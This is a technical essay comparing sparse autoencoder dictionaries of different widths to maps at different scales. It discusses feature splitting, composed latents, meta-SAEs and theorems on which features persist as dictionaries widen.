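"Towards Monosemanticity" predicts that features will form clusters, because features with similar effects on the output should have similar directions. For example, several features might respond to periods in different contexts. All of them would need to predict a space and a capital letter, so they would change the neurons' activations in much the same way.

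A narrow dictionary can merge such features with little error, as the earlier two-neuron example shows. Latents C and D have directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). A dictionary with room for only one latent could use the direction halfway between them, about (0.71, 0.71). Ignoring the small effect of the sparsity penalty, it would reconstruct the vector (4, 3) as (3.5, 3.5). The squared error is 0.5, or 2% of the vector's squared length of 25. If C and D were at right angles, the error from using a halfway direction would be 50%. Merging therefore adds the least error when features already point in almost the same direction.

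A narrow dictionary may be more useful than a wide one for some purposes, as a road atlas may be more useful than a street plan. In the 512-latent dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found small groups of latents that activate one another as the model writes. The base64 latent makes base64 tokens more likely, and these activate it again. Four latents together describe a simple version of how the model writes HTML, the code of web pages. This description fails when the model writes "href", which introduces the address of a link, and the same system is much more complicated in the wider dictionaries. But only fairly wide dictionaries have the chain of latents that reproduces part of "fitness for a particular purpose", a stock phrase from software licenses.

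This conjecture is the strongest realist version of the comparison with maps. On this view, the dictionaries are like USGS sheets at different scales, and behind them is an ideal largest-scale map that shows every feature separately. Kitcher's rejection of an ideal atlas implies that ordinary maps don't need such a map, only land to check them against. The conjecture adds that the land is already divided into a definite list of objects. Even if that were false, dictionaries of different widths could still be accurate maps of the same network.

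Bricken and colleagues raised the possibility that some features are continuous surfaces instead of single directions, in which case no finite list of directions would describe them uniquely. This might explain why latents keep splitting as dictionaries get wider. A wider dictionary would then be like a contour map with a smaller contour interval. There would be no correct number of latents, but a latent could still be inaccurate, as a contour line can be in the wrong place.

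*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the growing list of features to a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. The paper tests this on a network with 64 neurons, whose task limits how many meaningful features there can be. As the dictionary grew, the feature count leveled off when the sparsity coefficient was 0.1 or more, but kept rising when it was 0.01. Whether there seems to be a most detailed map can therefore depend on the training settings.

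The hundred latents for "the" raise a different doubt, which is that the network may represent "the" and "physics" separately and the SAE may be adding composed latents because they are sparser. Bricken and colleagues accept that the sparsity penalty may push in this direction, but they think the network itself uses some combinations. If it kept the two features separate, their contributions to the output scores would add up. Adding scores multiplies odds, so "the" would have to change the odds of "Lagrangian" against "energy" by the same factor in a physics paper as in a cookbook. A feature for the combination allows sharper predictions, which is a good reason for a network to have one but isn't evidence that this network does. Shi and colleagues also cite Leask and colleagues' later comparison of dictionaries as a reason for caution about treating single latents as basic units.

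### Merging latents and merging buildings

Merging latents is much like covering the dense parts of a town with a gray tint, as USGS does on its maps. The tint replaces houses that are close together on the ground, and the base64 latent in the 512-latent dictionary replaces latents that have similar directions in the larger dictionaries.

One important difference is that map readers know from the legend that a tint stands for many buildings, but nothing marks the single base64 latent as a merger. Researchers can discover this only by training a wider dictionary or studying the latent's activations closely.

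The second is that some USGS maps show a landmark, such as a church or a post office, inside the tint (*Topographic map symbols*, 2005), so the same spot has a general mark and a specific one. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, a dictionary that is optimal under the standard loss never has a latent that fires only when another, broader one is also firing. Such a dictionary couldn't keep a latent for all base64 text beside one for base64 digits, even if the network has a general base64 feature, so we can learn little about the network from the general latent's disappearance at 4,096 latents.

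Finally, cartographers start with the individual buildings and apply explicit rules. On its 1:24,000 maps, USGS shows permanent structures that control water, such as sluice gates, if they measure at least 40 feet. The minimum grows in proportion at smaller scales, to about 167 feet at 1:100,000, so anyone with the detailed map and a ruler can predict which gates will disappear. Each SAE, by contrast, learned its dictionary separately from the activations, so nobody merged the three base64 latents to make the single one. The closest thing to a selection rule is that wider dictionaries tend to contain rarer latents as well as more of them, but this gives no cut-off for a particular width.

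### The five tests

All three dictionaries describe the same layer of the same network, on text from the Pile, a large public collection, so in this respect they are like maps of the same territory.

There is no known way to convert one dictionary into another. The 0.4 threshold links latents that already exist, so we can't use it to calculate the 512-latent dictionary from the 4,096-latent one. The halfway direction suggests what a conversion might look like. We could average the directions of the three base64 latents, weighted by how much each one fires, to predict the direction of the single base64 latent in the smaller dictionary. This prediction could be wrong, so checking it would test the conversion.

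To measure accuracy, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and compared how much worse the model predicted text with how much worse it did when the layer was set to zero. By this measure, the 4,096-latent dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They warn that a zeroed layer may be an especially bad baseline, which would make these percentages too high. They set no threshold below which a dictionary would count as inaccurate.

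The base64 latents match well in content across widths. Three latents in a wider dictionary correspond to one in a narrower dictionary, and together they seem to cover its tokens. But Bricken and colleagues traced selected families of latents, not whole dictionaries. A latent for a rare subject at 16,384 may have no counterpart at 512. That would be harmless if a narrow dictionary should drop latents of that kind, but we have no rule for deciding which kinds it should drop.

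The independent check is the strongest part of the case because the tokenizer and the base64 decoder don't depend on the SAE. Bricken and colleagues also scored how much each token looks like base64 by comparing the probability of drawing its characters at random from the 64 with the token's probability in ordinary text. For example, the chance of drawing "zf" is 1/64², or 1 in 4,096. If "zf" made up one in a million ordinary tokens, it would be about 244 times as likely under base64.

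The letter latent's activity has a correlation of only 0.38 with the base64 score, compared with 0.74 for the main Arabic latent and a similar score for Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low correlation mostly to the base64 score being too broad. The score is also high for hexadecimal strings, another way of writing data, which have their own latent in both the 512- and 4,096-latent dictionaries. That explanation is plausible, and the decoder is better evidence than the correlation. Bricken and colleagues also found a close match for the letter latent in a second transformer, and a control with shuffled weights produced latents that were much harder to interpret.

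However, "Towards Monosemanticity" states that the latents for these detailed checks were chosen because they were easy to test. A few lines of code can recognize Arabic letters or decode base64, but there is no such simple test for text about fantasy games, which another latent in the same study responds to.

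## GPT-2 dictionaries compared latent by latent, from 768 to 98,304

Bricken and colleagues traced selected families of latents, while Leask and colleagues compared whole dictionaries latent by latent to see whether SAEs can find what they call canonical units. A canonical list of a network's features would be unique (it has no equally good variants), complete (it is missing nothing necessary) and atomic (no entry breaks down into simpler ones).

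A map doesn't have to be canonical. The 1:100,000 sheets leave out about half the stream length shown on the 1:24,000 sheets, and cartographers can draw the same town well in many ways. Similarly, a dictionary that isn't canonical can still be accurate in the way a map is, depending on how it falls short.

Leask and colleagues trained their eight GPT-2 SAEs, each twice as wide as the one before, on the residual stream at layer 8. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads and adds to. In GPT-2 Small it has 768 numbers per token, so the narrowest dictionary has one latent per dimension. They trained all eight on the same 300 million tokens of web text.

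| Width | L0 | Reconstruction error | Prediction loss recovered, compared with a zeroed layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

Some of the early improvement comes from using more latents per token, since L0 rises over the first few widths. From 3,072 onwards L0 stays between 42 and 44, but the error still falls by 40%.

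### Moving latents from one SAE to another

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its active latents, so Leask and colleagues can add a latent from a wide SAE to a narrow one, a method they call stitching. The latent's encoder row and decoder direction need no conversion because both SAEs work in the same activation space. The constant vectors are also nearly identical across widths, with cosine similarities of at least 0.997.

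The change in reconstruction error then shows whether the added latent contributes anything new. In the earlier two-neuron example, the narrow dictionary reconstructs the vector (4, 3) exactly, with latent A at 4 and B at 3. Adding C from the wide dictionary, which fires at 5 and contributes (4, 3) by itself, gives (8, 6) and raises the error from 0 to 25, because the sum counts the same content twice. If the narrow dictionary had contained only A, it would have reconstructed (4, 0), and adding B would have reduced the error from 9 to 0.

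Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues use a shortcut. For each latent in the wider SAE, they find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the narrower SAE. They call the latent novel if this similarity is below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent if it is above 0.7, meaning that it mostly repeats something already in the narrower dictionary. They chose the threshold after adding the second SAE's 1,536 latents, one at a time, to the first SAE. Latents with a similarity below about 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and those above it tended to increase it.

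For two published SAEs of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the change came at a cosine similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.7 for GPT-2. The square of the cosine similarity gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which is 49% at 0.7 and 16% at 0.4. A latent that barely counts as a repeat in Gemma can therefore have 84% of its squared length perpendicular to its nearest match.

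The shortcut also compares each wide latent with only one narrow latent at a time. Suppose a wide latent's direction is an equal mix of three narrow latents' directions, all at right angles to each other. Its cosine similarity with each is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it would count as novel in GPT-2 even though the narrow dictionary can already express it. Measuring the error gives some protection, because adding such a latent would usually make the error worse.

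### Novel latents

Of the 1,536 latents in the second GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) have no match above 0.7 among the 768 latents of the first. Retraining alone can't explain this, because 94% of latents have a match between SAEs of the same width. Adding all 657 to the narrow SAE reduces its error by almost 10%, from 2.72 to about 2.45, which is about half the reduction needed to reach the 1,536-latent SAE's error of 2.22.

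One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbors in the narrow dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, though that is well above chance, since two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions usually score within 0.04 of zero. Leask and colleagues compared the error of both SAEs on inputs where the latent fires and inputs where it doesn't:

| SAE | Error when the latent is silent | Error when it fires | Increase |
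|---|---|---|---|
| 768 latents | 2.70 | 3.29 | 0.59 |
| 1,536 latents | 2.23 | 2.52 | 0.29 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the "make sure" inputs worse than other inputs, but the drop in quality is twice as large for the narrow one. The pattern is similar on average across all 657 novel latents. Leask and colleagues conclude that narrow dictionaries both describe features coarsely and leave some out. They cite Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, where a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

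This is a serious problem for anybody who wants a complete list of features, but it doesn't count against the comparison with maps, because every small-scale map leaves things out. Cartographers choose what to omit by rule, so we can ask whether an SAE's omissions follow a rule too. Training should favor latents that reduce the error a lot, which are those that fire often or strongly. If the 657 novel latents fire more rarely or more weakly than the other 879, the narrow dictionary has dropped roughly what a cartographer would expect.

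Omissions are easier to detect in a dictionary than on a map. The USGS accuracy test doesn't count them, but an SAE's reconstruction error includes whatever the dictionary lacks. Researchers can look for gaps by finding inputs with unusually high error, as with "make sure".

### Swapping groups of latents

Adding reconstruction latents on their own would count the same information twice, so Leask and colleagues remove the matching narrow latents at the same time. They link a narrow latent to a wide one whenever their cosine similarity is above the threshold, then treat all latents that are connected, directly or through others, as one group. For example, if wide latent R matches narrow latent P, wide latent T matches narrow latent Q, and wide latent S matches both, all five form a group, and R, S and T replace P and Q in a single step.

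Adding the novel latents to the 768-latent SAE one by one, then swapping the groups, produces the 1,536-latent SAE. The same steps are repeated up to 12,288 latents. Adding novel latents raises L0, and swapping usually lowers it because wider dictionaries represent the same information with fewer active latents. The two effects seem to cancel over much of the series, since L0 is 42.4 at both 3,072 and 49,152 latents.

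Leask and colleagues write in one caption that swapping lowers the error on average, and in another that it generally raises it. The threshold may partly explain the conflict. In the two-neuron example, C has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with A but only 0.6 with B, so the rule would swap A for C and leave B in place. The reconstruction of (4, 3) becomes (4, 6), with an error of 9, and is exact again only when B is also removed. A single swap can therefore raise the error even if the complete set of swaps would not.

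Still, stitching is good evidence for the comparison with maps. Parts of one dictionary work inside another without adjustment, like a detailed town plan pasted onto a road map so that the streets meet the roads at the edges. But the shortcut searches for a narrow match for each wide latent, so it mostly doesn't show whether narrow latents disappear from wider dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that about 70% of the latents in 4,096-latent dictionaries for two text-embedding models had matches at every larger width they trained.

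### Blue squares

Some reconstruction latents have a high cosine similarity with several latents in the narrower SAE, which we wouldn't expect if broad latents simply split into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues suspect that the wider SAE has combined things that the narrower one kept apart.

They illustrate this with an imaginary network that represents three colors and three shapes. A narrow dictionary could have six latents, one for each color and each shape, and would use two for a blue square. A wide dictionary could have nine, one for each combination, and would use one. The loss is lower with nine latents. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has strength 1, the activations in the six-latent dictionary add up to 2, while the single composed latent has an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the composed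 latents add no information.

Composed latents require a larger dictionary. With ten colors and ten shapes, a latent for each color and each shape takes 20 entries, while a latent for each combination takes 100, and each combination occurs in only 1% of inputs if all are equally common. An SAE of limited width can usually put those entries to better use. So composed latents should become less common as the number of options grows, as Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) expect in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*.

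In their own experiments, Anders and colleagues used the smallest possible case, with two sets of two features in a network with two dimensions. There are four separate features and four possible pairs, so an SAE needs four latents to learn either. The SAEs learned the pairs whatever the learning rate and sparsity coefficient. They acknowledge that when every input contains a pair, the pairs are arguably the natural units, so they also trained SAEs on data in which 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. More SAEs then learned the separate features, but others still learned pairs. This is decent evidence that the sparsity penalty can produce composed latents, but not that it often does so in a real language model.

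### SAEs trained on SAEs

If the latents of a wide dictionary are combinations, another SAE might be able to break them into their parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs instead of the network's activations. They call it a meta-SAE. It has 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and uses about four of them for each direction.

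The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein, which breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with R. One for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less convincingly, Californian cities.

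Leask and colleagues also tested how well meta-latents identify the latents they make up. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each meta-latent based on the latents that use it. They then gave the model the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so a hint such as "scientific and German" would often have been enough. The test therefore shows that the meta-latents are informative, but it doesn't show that they are the right parts to divide a latent into.

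The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. Four directions picked from 2,304 random ones would typically explain about 5%, so the latents clearly have a lot in common. The other 45% is unexplained, and part of the Einstein latent may be peculiar to Einstein. The overlap also doesn't prove that the latents are made up of smaller units. Bricken and colleagues expected features with similar effects to have similar directions, so a meta-latent could represent what a cluster of similar features has in common even if the network treats each feature as a single unit.

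The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. Many have a close match in the 3,072-latent dictionary. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE got only slightly worse. The meta-SAE was trained only on the wide dictionary, not on GPT-2's activations, just as USGS technicians traced the 1:100,000 sheets from the 1:24,000 ones. It could easily have looked different from a narrow dictionary trained directly on the activations, but the two were much alike. Training a meta-SAE is the closest thing so far to a rule for converting one width into another.

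Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains a meta-SAE together with an ordinary SAE of 20,480 latents to discourage composed latents. The ordinary SAE is penalized when the meta-SAE can easily rebuild the ordinary SAE's decoder directions. On GPT-2 Large, this reduced the tendency of latents to fire together by 7.5%. It also raised a score for how accurately written descriptions predict the latents' activity from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1. These gains are modest, since reconstruction error rose by 9.3% and only 51.6% of the latents scored better than their counterparts in ordinary training. Levinson grants that a latent for Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry. Other researchers build nested dictionaries, in which each wider dictionary contains the narrower ones.

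### Choosing a width for the task

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique, complete and atomic set of latents, because narrow dictionaries leave things out and wide ones contain combinations. They therefore advise choosing the width to suit the task. They tested how well a single latent could predict properties of a text, such as whether an Amazon review is positive, and found that the effect of width varied between the eight data sets. When they tested removing one concept without disturbing others, wider dictionaries tended to do worse, though the decline was not steady.

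Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that researchers demand atomicity, uniqueness and completeness without deciding what the units are for. In their account, a dictionary with too few latents has to omit or merge concepts, and one with too many has dead latents or duplicates. This assumes there is a right number of concepts, but Zhang and Wang define the concepts at a stated level of detail, as a mapmaker does when drawing up a legend. Spare entries could also hold composed latents such as "blue square", which is neither dead nor a duplicate.

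The experiments do not establish that no width would be enough. Comparing two dictionaries can show that the narrower one is incomplete, but not that the widest one is. The widest here is much smaller than Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Leask and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with having studied only two language models. All eight GPT-2 SAEs also had the same sparsity coefficient. A wide dictionary with a weaker sparsity penalty might keep "blue" and "square" as separate latents, because the penalty encourages combining them.

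### Maps whose entries are combinations

On a map that covers towns with a gray tint, each building belongs to one tinted area. Composed latents don't nest this way, because a "blue square" latent belongs under both "blue" and "square".

The best counterpart in cartography is probably an overlay. A map might have one layer for three counties and another for three river basins that cut across them. It needs six labels, and every place has two. Mapping software can cut the land along both sets of boundaries, which gives up to nine pieces with one label each. Both versions are accurate, and converting between them is exact, since merging the pieces that share a county gives back the county.

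Latents can behave in the same way. Suppose the directions for the three shapes lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that they add up to zero, and the color directions are at right angles to that plane. Averaging the directions for "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" then gives exactly the direction for "blue", because the shapes cancel out. So "blue" can be described as a merger of three latents from the wide dictionary, just as "blue square" can be described as a combination of two from the narrow one. Peng and colleagues describe latents in narrow dictionaries as mixtures of latents in their widest one, which is the reverse of what Leask and colleagues do. Splitting and composition can be the same relationship if we look only at the directions.

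USGS also combines symbols, marking a wooded marsh by printing the marsh pattern over the green tint for woodland. A reader can see both parts of that symbol, but breaking up the Einstein latent took a second SAE, which explains only about half of the variance in the directions.

The stronger objection is that land, unlike a network, doesn't compute anything. Suppose the network keeps color and shape separate, and the text used to train the SAEs never mentions a blue triangle. The six-latent dictionary can still rebuild the activations for a blue triangle, but the composed dictionary has only eight latents, and none of them fits. A map overlay can't fail this way, because if no land lies in both a certain county and a certain basin, the overlay has nothing to show there. Interventions would also differ. Switching off "blue" takes one change in the six-latent dictionary and three in the composed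 dictionary with all nine combinations, and if the network has a single feature for blue, those three changes amount to one change in the network.

The overlay is therefore fair support for treating the wide dictionary as a record of which inputs are blue squares, but much weaker support for treating it as a list of the network's parts. Similarly, someone who assumed that each of the nine pieces of land was a district with its own government would have every boundary right but be wrong about who governs the land.

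## Latents that persist from 512 to 131,072 in text-embedding models

How often a concept appears in text is a good predictor of whether a dictionary has a latent for it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* with three SAEs for the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They took four groups of 100 to 200 things with unambiguous one-word names: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each name, they ran a short prompt, picked the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Claude describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions was specifically about that thing.

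Common names nearly always had a latent and rare names mostly had none, but wider SAEs had latents for rarer names. In all three SAEs, a name had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A latent counted as live if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary width | Dead latents | Live latents | One divided by the live latents |
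|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | once in about 12 million tokens |

When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

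The SAE keeps roughly the most common concepts, much as a map shows every town above a certain population, with a lower limit on more detailed maps. Neither the base64 comparison nor Töpfer and Pillewizer's formula provided this kind of selection rule.

The rule is only approximate. Templeton and colleagues counted a name by searching for it with a space on each side, which counts the verb "lead" as the metal. A latent that fired on one token in 12 million would have a 43% chance of never firing in a 10-million-token sample, so some of the "dead" latents may be rare. A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. The widest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Claude could list all of them.

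Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple reason why an SAE should behave like this. Suppose each feature is either present at strength 1 or absent, and the features' directions are at right angles. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs, while a feature with one adds only the sparsity coefficient, say 0.2. A latent for a feature in 1% of inputs then lowers the average loss by 0.008, and one for a feature in 0.1% of inputs lowers it by 0.0008, so the best use of 1,000 latents is to cover the 1,000 most common features. The argument can fail if a common feature is a continuous surface that the SAE can keep covering more finely. In a simulation with one such feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues couldn't tell whether real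 SAEs behave this way.

### Atomic features

Peng and colleagues built a theory on the same idea in October 2026 and tested it on text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector instead of producing one per token. They postulate that every embedding is a sum of directions from one fixed list, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present, and that no text uses more than some number K of them. They call these directions atomic features. A headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon might use the directions for tennis, each player, England and a decisive win.

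The list has many more features than the vector has dimensions, so the postulate needs a condition that makes the features recoverable from the vector. Any combination of up to 2K directions must be at least a fixed fraction as long as its weight vector. Two different descriptions with K features each differ by a combination of at most 2K directions, so they can't add up to the same vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) showed that if few features are active at once, the number that one layer can hold in an accessible form grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

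From the postulate they derive a uniqueness theorem. Suppose somebody builds a rival dictionary that rebuilds every embedding exactly and meets the same length condition. The theorem has two consequences:

- No rival of any size can describe every text with fewer than K entries, and a rival that matches the atomic dictionary in both size and K is the same dictionary in a different order.
- A rival with even one entry fewer must use at least 2K entries for some text.

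Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree" to save effort. But to describe a tree standing alone, that person also needs a word for "no sidewalk", so the new word no longer saves effort.

The theorem also requires the inputs to be rich, which roughly means that every set of K features occurs together in some possible text, with strengths that vary freely. The blue squares of the earlier example don't meet this requirement, because no input is both blue and red, and because "blue" and "square" always have strength 1. These fixed strengths let a single composed latent rebuild a blue square perfectly, which it couldn't do if the strength of "blue" varied while that of "square" stayed at 1. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the example, and the dispute becomes whether real text is more like the blue squares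 or the rich inputs. Richness is a strong assumption, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could take the theorem's strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate.

### The recovery principle

Real SAEs have too few latents for the whole list and don't rebuild embeddings exactly. A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Put the atomic features in order of how many texts they occur in, and let $p_i$ be the share of texts that contain feature $i$. For a dictionary with $m$ latents, let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all the features after the $m$-th. The dictionary is sure to contain a latent for feature $i$ if

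$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

Here $C$ is a constant that depends on how close a match one wants, but not on the width. The latent must match the feature both in its direction and in the texts on which it fires. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the guarantee extends to rarer features. The theorem assumes that the SAE may use exactly K latents per text, that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that no feature always accompanies another. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions themselves, used AI to prove the final statements, and checked the results with the proof checker Lean.

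For example, suppose the share of texts containing feature $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$. In the same units, $T(m)$ is about $1/m$. If $C$ were 1, feature $i$ would be on the guaranteed list whenever $1/i^2 \ge 1/m$, or equivalently $i \le \sqrt{m}$. The list would then have 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. More generally, if the shares fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the number of guaranteed features grows like $m^{1-1/\alpha}$.

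So the guaranteed list gets longer but shrinks as a share of the dictionary, here from 1.6% to 0.3%. The true $C$ is larger than 1, which weakens the guarantee further. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak. In their simulations, with up to 4,096 known features and exactly eight active at a time, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

The principle also depends on some features being far more common than others. If all features were equally common, $T(m)$ would stay larger than any single $p_i$ until the dictionary was nearly as long as the full list. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern on artificial data in which every feature was active with probability 0.2. The SAEs' scores for recovering pairs of features rose sharply only around the width equal to the true number of features. Real concepts vary widely in frequency, so this is less of a worry for text.

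### Matches at every larger width

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings from two models, Google's gemini-embedding-2, which produces 3,072 numbers per text, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which produces 4,096. The texts were about 90 million questions, answers and passages from 13 public data sets, many in languages other than English. The SAEs had nine widths, doubling from 512 to 131,072. For each text, an SAE kept its 32 highest-scoring latents at widths up to 4,096, 64 at widths from 8,192 to 32,768, and 128 at the two largest widths.

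Latents at different widths were matched one-to-one if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A latent was called persistent if it had a match at every larger width. The test was then repeated with narrow SAEs that, like the widest ones, could use 128 latents per text.

| Embedding model | Width | Persistent latents | Share of the dictionary | Share when 128 latents are active |
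|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 512 | 303 | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Gemini | 4,096 | 2,974 | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| Gemini | 32,768 | 15,881 | 48.5% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron | 512 | 259 | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| Nemotron | 4,096 | 2,841 | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Nemotron | 32,768 | 12,750 | 38.9% | 41.5% |

About 70% of the latents at width 4,096 have a match at each of the five larger widths. Perfect agreement could not be expected, since a second Gemini SAE of width 4,096, trained from a different seed, matched only 87% of the original's latents. When Peng and colleagues compared the texts on which latents fire instead of the latents' directions, again with a threshold of 0.7, 59.7% of latents persisted for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

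The number of persistent latents grows with width, as the recovery principle predicts, though the share of latents that persist is highest in the middle of the table. Persistent latents also tend to be more common than non-persistent ones, though less reliably at the smallest widths. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time.

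A comparison with k-means, a standard method for sorting data into groups, shows that this result is not automatic. K-means puts each text into exactly one group, so the average group has to shrink as groups are added, from 0.2% of the texts with 512 groups to less than 0.001% with 131,072. All the groups become finer together, like a map of counties redrawn as parishes. In the SAEs, the number of latents that fire on a large share of texts stays about the same as the dictionary widens, and the additional latents are mostly rare. This pattern partly reflects the SAE settings, because the width and the number of active latents limit how common the average latent can be. Peng and colleagues therefore plotted the same comparison with 128 active latents at every width.

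### Dictionaries from different texts

The recovery principle also implies that two SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. To test this, Peng and colleagues divided 12 of the data sets into those built from Wikipedia and the rest, and separately into two random halves. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on each part, then compared these SAEs with one another and with the SAE for the full collection. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had a match.

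For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions, all at right angles to each other, along which the data vary most. At most 15% of those directions matched between collections, and about 1% did in the typical pair. This baseline is rather easy to beat, because the method's later directions are close to arbitrary when the data vary about equally along several of them. A more informative result is that latents common in both collections were much more likely to have a match than the others.

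They also compared the two embedding models, matching latents by the texts they fire on because the models' activation spaces share no directions. At width 131,072, about 11,000 latents (8% of the dictionary) matched at a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 matched at 0.5. The shared latents included ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code.

The frequencies in the theorem are those in the SAE's training texts. A feature that is important to the network but rare in those texts goes missing, much as detail is lost in the desert, which USGS surveyed at a coarser scale. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate a feature's frequency in the SAEs' training data from its frequency in Claude's, because the two datasets closely resembled each other.

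### The latent that disappears and returns

Bricken and colleagues' single base64 latent was replaced by three narrower ones, which is odd if broad latents persist. Peng and colleagues explain this with another theorem, about families of features in which a specific feature never occurs without a general one. A sufficiently wide dictionary should have latents for both, so a broad latent that splits as the dictionary grows should return when the dictionary grows further. They call this mesoscale feature splitting because the splitting happens only at middle widths.

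They tested it on properties that anyone can check without an SAE: the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For each category they chose the best single latent on half of the data and scored it on the other half using F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. A latent that fires on 80 of 100 target words and on 20 other words scores 0.8. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072.

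Such scores call for caution. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), the scores of an untrained SAE rose steadily as its width went from 128 to 4,096, because a larger pool of latents contains more chance matches. Testing on separate data removes much of this advantage, and chance can't explain a score that falls before it rises.

This happened with words beginning with "a". For the Gemini latent that best detects these words, the table shows the share of held-out words in each group on which it fired.

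| Width | Active latents per text | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% | 96% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% | 37% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 96% |

The dictionary of width 2,048 has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which fires on 78% to 89% of its own group. The dictionary of width 131,072 has both latents like these and the general one.

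Peng and colleagues explain the pattern using molecules, their term for latents that mix several atomic features. Suppose the atomic features are "pet", "cat" and "dog", their directions are at right angles, and every text is about either a pet cat or a pet dog. Each feature has strength 1 when present.

- With one latent, the best direction is two parts "pet", one part "cat" and one part "dog". It fires on every text, and a pet cat comes back as "pet" plus half of "cat" and half of "dog", an error of 25%.
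- With two latents, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". The reconstruction is exact, but no latent fires on all pets.
- With three latents, the dictionary can have "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, and one latent fires on all pets again.

In this example, the third latent doesn't improve accuracy, because two latents already reconstruct everything exactly, with one active latent per text instead of two. The third becomes useful when the strengths vary, so that a text can be strongly about cats but only faintly about pets. The SAE must also be allowed two active latents per text.

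The number of active latents matters more than the width. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit for the narrow SAEs to 128 active latents per text, the same as for the widest ones, the dip in the "a" latent's score disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit. In their main experiment the limit rose with the width, so the return of the "a" latent at 131,072 is weak evidence that width alone brings general latents back.

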